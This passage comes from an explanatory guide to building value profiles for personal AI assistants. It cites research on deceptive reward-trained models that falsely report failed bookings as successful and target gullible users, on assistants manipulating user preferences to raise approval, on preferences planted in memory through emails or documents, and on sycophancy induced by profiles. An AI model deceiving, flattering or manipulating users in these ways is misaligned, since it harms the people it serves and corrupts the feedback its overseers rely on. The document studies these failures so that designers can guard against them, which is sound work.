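Better evidence comes from an experiment that recorded what people did. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analyzed data from 657 people. Everyone first listened for five minutes as they normally would. Before a second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone.

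Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered. The researchers also told a random half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group used likes and dislikes on 3.6 more songs than the other half, quickly skipped 3.0 more, and listened to each song for less time.

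Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. That can't easily explain why people used likes and dislikes less after being told about listening time, since those instructions didn't mention likes or dislikes. But the experiment doesn't show that people avoid things they enjoy. The only evidence for that is what participants wrote about their own habits. One, for example, wrote that they sometimes held back a thumbs-up to avoid filling their feed with similar artists. ChatGPT classified 47% of the written answers as clear cases of steering, but this figure varied a lot between runs.

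A company might respond by tracking something harder to fake, such as how fast people scroll. In the 2023 paper, Cen and colleagues warn that users will find out and start adjusting their scrolling too. They suggest letting users choose among algorithms and give feedback directly, so they don't have to communicate through clicks.

Haupt and colleagues propose three other remedies, each with a cost:

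- **Ignoring some behavior.** The platform promises not to learn from content that nearly everyone likes, so people can enjoy it freely. It then has less to go on, and later recommendations may get worse.
- **Favoring small groups.** The platform assumes that minority tastes are more common than its data suggest. More folk fans get folk music, but so do some people who don't want it.
- **Choosing better content for new users.** The platform starts with items that are enjoyable and also reveal differences in taste. Few items do both well.

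Wendy's assistant could offer a "don't learn from this" button, which she could press when she looks up payday loans for a nephew. About 30% of the TikTok users said they would watch different things if they had a private mode. The button works only if users trust it, and a user who presses it for everything embarrassing will leave a flattering record.

### Systems that gain by changing the user

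A system rewarded for user approval can raise its score by serving people better or by making them easier to please. Suppose Wendy approves of only 60% of an assistant's suggestions because she prefers local shops. If she stopped caring where things came from, she would approve of 90%. The assistant could change her mind by praising the big online retailer for three months, but this would annoy her at first.

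| What the assistant does | Approval, months 1–3 | Approval, months 4–12 | Average for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her as she is | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Changes her mind first | 50% | 90% | 80% |

This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Training that rewards approval over a whole year will favor whatever behavior produces the higher average approval. The profile would look accurate throughout, because Wendy's answers and purchases would come to match the assistant's predictions.

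Rewarding only immediate approval would deter the assistant from starting its campaign in this example, because starting it would lose 10 points. It would still leave room for tricks that raise approval immediately.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to manipulate and deceive users in conversations of only one or two turns. When a booking tool failed, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error and rated bad news poorly. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead. It also learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement.

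In one version, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to give harmful advice to those users while treating almost everyone else properly. It identified them from background information about each user, which described some as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. This is the most important result for personal profiles, because a stored profile would contain the same kind of information.

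The users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behavior, so the study doesn't show how often real assistants would learn it. Most of the tricks exploited weaknesses users already had rather than changing what they wanted. The model came closest to changing what users wanted when it advised those who were undecided about something harmful, such as trying smoking. It learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. But the simulation had users who went ahead enjoy the experience and then rate the model more highly, a setup the researchers call unrealistic.

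Williams and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the harmful behavior. Mixing safety examples into the training helped only a little, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Having another language model remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes produced a model that manipulated people more subtly. Standard tests for toxicity and flattering agreement often failed to detect the behavior.

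In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed a different remedy for recommender systems. Before releasing a system, the designer uses past data to predict how it would shift users' preferences, then penalizes shifts outside a safe range. One way to set that range is to estimate how people's preferences would have changed without the system. The method worked in simulations. In practice, the designer would have to predict what Wendy would have come to like without the assistant, and some changes she would welcome, such as learning to enjoy cooking, may depend on the assistant's help.

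It is harder to decide whether to judge the result by Wendy's values in January or in December. The campaign against local shops was a harm by her January values, and it was a success by her December values only because it had changed them. In a 2024 paper on preferences that an AI can influence, Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining such a system's goal. They found that each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. A company can at least keep a dated copy of each user's early answers and ask the user about any large change. It can also compare users with a group whose assistant doesn't learn from approval.

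Even without such training, an assistant can push people toward a choice because of what its memory contains. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models on 20 questions that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With neutral information in memory, the models almost never made the choice for the user. When the memory included a note that the user liked short answers, Gemini named an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek in 33%, and the other three models in 3% to 15%.

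Wendy asked for short answers too. If she wants help choosing a care home, her assistant might name one without mentioning that it costs more but is closer to her brother. If she accepts, the choice goes into her record as evidence of what she values.

Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. When the researchers planted a preference in the models' memory, DeepSeek chose for the user in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%, though two of the five models were barely affected. Planting the preference in an email, a search result or a document also worked. A store could hide a line about Wendy's supposed tastes in a newsletter, and an assistant that reads her email might act on it. In one set of tests, making the models answer in two stages cut the share of answers that decided for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 35% to 5% for Gemini. A designer can also let only preferences that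 come from Wendy into her profile, and keep out text that merely arrived in her inbox.

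## Combining the inputs and using them to guide an AI

Each of the four inputs misses something that another can supply, so a designer who can use several should work in this order:

1. Decide what the assistant will do with the profile. Buying toner and advising on a care home require different information, and a mistake about the care home costs far more.
2. Choose the inputs by the stakes and by how much time the user is willing to give.
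3. Collect them, starting with the user's own words, before a checklist or a guess by the assistant can influence the answers.
4. Summarize them in a profile the user can read. Keep what the user said apart from what the assistant inferred, and record disagreements instead of averaging them away.
5. Let the user correct the profile by showing what each line would make the assistant do.
6. Test the profile on choices that played no part in building it.
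7. Revise it when the user's life changes, an entry expires or the predictions get worse.

For the second step, a rough guide might look like this:

| What the assistant will do | Time from the user | Reasonable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder supplies and sort email | A minute or two | Past orders and replies, plus a few sentences of description |
| Shop and send messages without asking each time | About 15 minutes | A fuller description with the warning and checklist, the 57-item questionnaire, and direct questions about each task |
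| Advise on care, debt or a career | Half an hour or more, over several days | All of these, plus an interview about cases like the decision at hand |

Even with the fullest profile, the assistant should ask before doing anything Wendy can't undo.

Designers tend to neglect the last step. In *From Recall to Forgetting*, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) tested four language models and six memory systems on conversations that spanned weeks to months, and found that they often reused information that later messages had made invalid. Such an assistant may keep buying groceries for two after Wendy's brother moves out again.

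### What the profile should look like

The summary can be free-form prose or follow a fixed outline. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, November 2026) compared the two using 100 people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. A language model read each person's survey answers and wrote two profiles of the same length, one free-form and one in three parts: background, how the person makes decisions, and what the person values and will pay for. Two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, then used the profiles to predict answers that the first model had not seen.

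| Advantage of the three-part profile, in percentage points | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 120 answers | 1.05 | 0.57 (could be chance) |
| 40 questions about buying a product at a given price | 2.15 | 1.38 |

The gains came mostly from the pricing questions, which made up a third of the answers but only one of the 17 tasks. When Ye and colleagues gave every task equal weight, the three-part profile had no significant overall advantage over free-form text. They also caution that they used one group of respondents and two models from the same family, and that the two profiles differed in content as well as organization.

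Neither deleting the headings nor letting the profile writer infer more from the same answers made a detectable difference. Adding the part on what people value and will pay for raised accuracy on pricing by about 3 points, but it also made the profile longer in this test, which could explain the gain. The same addition lowered accuracy on two questions about sunk costs by 7 to 11 points. A designer should therefore worry less about the profile's outline than about whether it covers the decisions the assistant will make.

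A fixed structure is still useful for managing the profile. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling the information in it with a scope, a date, a level of confidence and a source. Wendy's entry might read "Avoids debt, except in family emergencies", with a note that she said so in her March interview and that it applies to all purchases. If she later withdraws the interview, the assistant can find every line that came from it.

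### Blunt or gentle?

Suppose Wendy wants to leave the roofing company and open her own bookkeeping practice. She asks the assistant to comment on her business plan and adds a line to her self-description: "Be blunt. Don't spare my feelings." Over the next few weeks, the assistant sometimes offers two versions of a comment and asks which she prefers. She picks the gentler one in 23 of 30 pairs.

Conflicts like this are probably common. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants briefly described their values and wrote a short "constitution", a set of principles that an AI should always follow. They also used sliders to rate how much various qualities of an AI's answers mattered to them. Then they had live conversations with AI models, usually six each, on subjects of their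 choice. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

After each conversation, participants rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of the best answer. These ratings correlated only weakly with what they had said in the survey, so a designer can't assume that stated and observed preferences will match. The weak correlation doesn't prove that participants had misdescribed themselves, since someone who values creativity may have no use for it in a question about taxes.

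Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for an experiment on which kind of evidence produces better answers (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). Each talked to four versions of an AI without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B. The second was trained on everyone's earlier ratings pooled together. The third was trained on the same ratings but also had a small set of numbers learned for each person. The fourth was a generic model with a description of the person in its prompt, either basic demographic facts alone or those facts plus a written summary of the person's preferences.

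| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Hypothetical weekly payment compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Generic, with a profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training produced answers that people preferred, mostly because the model learned what people like in general. Adjusting to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. Putting a profile in the prompt made the answers less popular, largely because they were shorter. When the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted version was no longer significantly less likely to be someone's favorite, while the individually trained version kept a significant lead over the generic one. These models were small even then,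 and a current one might make much better use of a written profile.

The training also made the models more flattering and more specific, each by about half a point on a ten-point scale, as scored by another language model. At equal length, an extra point of flattery went with a rating 2.3 points higher, and an extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. By these figures, the added flattery corresponds to about 1.1 rating points and the added specificity to about 2.2. People were mostly rewarding concrete answers, but a system that learns from their ratings will also learn to flatter.

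The designer should therefore check what else differed between the comments before concluding that Wendy wants gentleness. In 18 of the 30 pairs, the gentler version was also clearly longer, and she chose it 15 times. In the 12 pairs of similar length, she chose it 8 times, which could easily be chance. The subject also seems to matter. She chose the gentler version in 17 of the 18 pairs about her writing or her abilities, but in only 6 of the 12 about the numbers in the plan.

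The designer now has several ways to resolve the conflict:

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the description | She wrote it with a purpose in mind, and an unmentioned flaw could cost her savings | She may have described who she would like to be, and harsh comments may make her stop asking |
| Follow the ratings | They are reactions to real comments on her own plan | People reward length and flattery in the moment |
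| Aim for the middle | It limits the damage if either source is wrong | The comments may still sting and yet leave out flaws |
| Vary by subject | Both sources could be right about different things | Thirty choices are too few to be sure where the line is |
| Mention every flaw, but kindly | It satisfies both sources if "blunt" meant "leave nothing out" | It takes more words, and she also asked for short answers |
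| Ask her | Only she knows what she meant | It takes her time, and the wording may sway her |

One argument for using the self-description is that people's stated wishes are stable. When the returning PRISM participants saw what they had written about AI behavior two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people readily approve statements presented as their own, so the figure probably overstates how settled the participants' wishes were.

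For a business plan, the best choice is to mention every serious flaw, word it kindly, and check with Wendy that this is what she wants. A kind tone costs her a few seconds of reading, while a missing flaw could put her in debt, which she dreads. The assistant can show her what the choice means with real comments:

- "You have three clients and the plan needs fifteen. You'll run out of money in June."
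- "The budget is easy to follow. It needs fifteen clients, though, and you have three, so you'd run out of money in June."
- "The budget is easy to follow, and with your experience the clients will come."

The first two comments contain the same warning. The third is gentle because it omits that warning, and a system that learned only from Wendy's ratings could come to favor comments like it. If Wendy says she wants the first version for numbers and the second for anything about her own abilities, the profile should record both rules, with her "Be blunt" as the source and her ratings as the reason for the exception.

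The designer found the pattern by searching through the 30 choices, so those choices can't also confirm it. Suppose the assistant predicts her next 20 choices before she makes them and gets 15 right, while always predicting "gentle" would have got 12 right. That is encouraging but could be luck. The assistant should treat the rule as provisional, keep checking it, and watch whether she fixes the problems the assistant points out.

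### When the profile doesn't cover the request

Wendy's rule for business plans won't help if she writes one evening that the supplier shouted at her on the phone. She may want advice, sympathy or help seeing the matter differently. Her profile covers debt, family and toner, so searching it for passages similar to her message will find the unpaid invoice but nothing about how she likes to be comforted.

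*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem profile-preference conceptual misalignment. The system has one kind of information about a person but needs another, so it needs a rule that links the two. In the paper's main example, a user's chats about sports may reveal a personality trait, and psychologists have found that personality traits are associated with particular ways of handling distress.

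Researchers invented 3,504 users, each with up to four past conversations that contained hints about their personality, job and interests. In one task, a model read about an upsetting event and had to respond with a way of coping that suited the user's personality. Without any history, six models chose a suitable strategy 21.5% of the time on average. The full history lowered this to 18.4%, and a written summary raised it only to 24.2%. Models trained on other users' conversations wrote replies that were more similar to the reference answers, but chose a suitable strategy only 18.0% of the time.

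The trained models were right every time when the history included a plain statement of how the user preferred to cope, which is a strong argument for asking users directly. If Wendy has once told the assistant that she wants to vent before hearing advice, it doesn't need to infer this from her taste in sports.

The benchmark can't measure how often real users would be disappointed, because its "right" answers come from average links between personality and coping. A reply could be exactly what an individual wants and still count as wrong. Jiang and colleagues themselves say that such links are weak starting guesses and shouldn't override what users say directly. *Towards Natural Personalization*, a benchmark by Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), also used invented users. Models had more trouble with preferences that users only implied, and with applying known preferences to new situations.

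### Assistants that agree too readily

An assistant can also rely too heavily on a profile. If it knows that Wendy longs for independence, it may tell her that her business plan is wonderful. Researchers call such excessive agreement sycophancy.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum, rewritten to sound like a student's. Forum readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest they were at all at fault. The models answered with no background, with a student's past conversations, or with a short memory profile drawn from them.

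| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with past conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the five models, a short profile did far more harm than the long conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may have caused part of the effect. Jain and colleagues also had two of the models explain political topics, and the explanations moved toward a student's own politics only when the model could infer those politics.

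In a larger test at Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*) gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited agreement, and counted only agreement that the facts or the situation didn't justify. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the invented user just before the message raised such agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the profile's content mattered more than its presence. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a company should test the model it uses.

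When a long technical conversation came between the profile and the message, the profile's effect fell to 3.9 points. Separating them this way is a poor fix because it would also make the assistant more likely to miss the entries that matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out of tasks that require correcting the user. The assistant could judge Wendy's budget without seeing her profile, then use the profile to decide how to word the result.

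For other requests, *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) suggests sorting stored preferences by how much they should affect an answer. If someone likes Sichuan food, the assistant should ignore that when they ask about the weather and may consider it when they order dinner. If they are vegetarian, every food order should respect that. Sensitive details need more care because mentioning them can embarrass the user even when they seem relevant. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic surgery.

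### Stereotypes and lost variety

Assistants can stereotype users, as digital twins do. In the PRISM-X experiment, prompts with only demographic facts got an average rating of 52 out of 100, compared with 59 for prompts that also included a summary of the person's preferences. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles led models to give stereotyped answers, and that real conversation history partly corrected this.

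Stereotypes can get into the profile itself. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), 12 models inferred things about 150 invented users that the evidence didn't support. The rate of these unsupported inferences was 44.8% for users who fitted common stereotypes and 37.0% for users who defied them, though most of the errors were inventions rather than stereotypes. Some guesses are also insulting. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that one generated profile of a researcher treated slightly awkward phrasing as a sign that the researcher wasn't a native English speaker.

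An assistant that always picks the likeliest option can change what a person's life looks like, even if its profile of them is accurate. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Facebook pages that 1,000 people followed. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that the same person already followed. It favored the more popular pages, whereas unbiased picks would have been about as popular and as varied as a random half of that person's pages. Giving it a profile of the person reduced this tendency by more than half but also narrowed the range of topics its choices covered.

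In a second study, 348 people picked 10 to 15 movies, books or podcasts from a list of 150, and agents picked the same number for them. The agent without a profile again chose much more popular items than people did. The agent with a profile chose less popular items than the people themselves, so profiles don't always make people's choices more alike. But its selections were again less varied than those of the agent without one. An assistant that knows Wendy likes cooking and crime novels may pick only those for her, and she might never discover other things she would enjoy, such as podcasts about shipwrecks.

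Advice can narrow in the same way. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that profiles and stored memories led the models to leave out options useful to the user. To counter this, the assistant could include some suggestions the profile doesn't predict and label them as such. For a big decision, it should list the main options before using the profile to rank them.

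### Consent, access and deletion

The returning PRISM participants rated profiling methods that rely on their explicit statements and judgments at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer things without asking. They were least willing to accept the use of physical responses and psychological characteristics, and chat history fell in between.

A profile of someone's values is also hard to keep free of sensitive information. A high score on tradition can suggest that someone is religious, and Wendy's email reveals her father's health. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including inferences. A company needs a legal basis to build a profile. If the profile reveals health, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or sexual orientation, the company usually needs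 explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this stricter protection also covers data that reveal such things only indirectly.

Under the GDPR, users can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and, with some exceptions, have the data deleted. The company normally has a month to respond. It must also make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. The right to take data to another service covers what the user provided but not what the company inferred, so users who switch assistants may be unable to transfer part of their profile. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, so designers should check the current text.

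In the United States, users' rights depend largely on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which applies mainly to larger businesses, counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to profile someone's preferences or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers can ask to see these inferences even if the company generated them internally. The right to deletion is weaker because the law's wording covers information that a business collected from the consumer. A Californian may therefore be able to read and dispute an inference but not insist on its removal.

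A designer can offer more than the law requires. The assistant should ask separately for permission to read email, to infer values from it and to share the results, and it should make no sensitive inferences unless the user turns them on. When Wendy deletes an email, the assistant should also delete every profile entry that depends on it. Deletion is harder when the company has used her data for training. In the PRISM-X design, a company could erase the numbers specific to her, but her ratings would also have shaped the shared model, and completely removing their influence would generally require retraining that model.

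### Checking whether it worked

The most direct test of a profile is whether it predicts choices that the assistant hasn't seen. Its accuracy can be compared with that of guessing the average answer across users, and with how often the user gives the same answer when asked again. It is also useful to compare the assistant with one that has no profile. If Wendy rates the answers from both just as highly, storing her data hasn't improved the answers she gets.

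Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their returning participants. It ranked the four versions of the AI in the right order overall. But when it held its own conversations, it identified a participant's favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their stated favorite 69% of the time.

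The Perceived Value Alignment Scale measures whether users feel that an assistant acts on what matters to them, which accurate predictions don't show. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) developed this questionnaire in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. It has 13 items, with a six-item short form, and users answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Eight items measure whether the system seems to understand the user, such as "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure whether its actions fit the user's aims. These are all worded negatively, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so the designer subtracts each answer from 6. The score for each part is the average of its items, and the total is the average of the two parts' scores.

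Suppose Wendy answers the short form with 4, 4 and 5 on understanding and 4, 3 and 4 on the negative items. Her understanding score is 4.3. The negative items are reverse-scored to 2, 3 and 2, so her actions score is 2.3 and her total is 3.3. Taken at face value, she feels understood but doesn't get what she wants, so the designer should look for faults in what the assistant does rather than in how it talks.

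Wendy's scores could also come from a tendency to agree with everything. Every understanding item is worded positively and every action item negatively, so someone with that tendency will score high on understanding and low on actions. The researchers dropped their only positive action item because it fitted the rest poorly. The two parts may therefore partly reflect how the items are phrased. A designer who sees Wendy's pattern should ask her for an example of something the assistant got wrong.

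The scale did pass several tests. Each part was internally consistent (alpha about 0.9), and people gave lower scores to a travel assistant that planned a trip to London, Ontario, for someone who wanted London, England. But participants were English speakers in the US and UK who judged videos and written scenarios, not assistants they had used. No norms exist yet, so a score of 3.3 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of another version of the assistant or a score from an earlier month.

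Hegemann and colleagues also warn that a system trained to raise its score may learn to seem understanding without understanding the user. They recommend pairing the scale with measures that don't depend on the user's impression. For purchases, the company can count returns and canceled orders. For Wendy's business plan, it can plant a few obvious errors in test versions of the budget and check whether the assistant still points them out when her profile is switched on.
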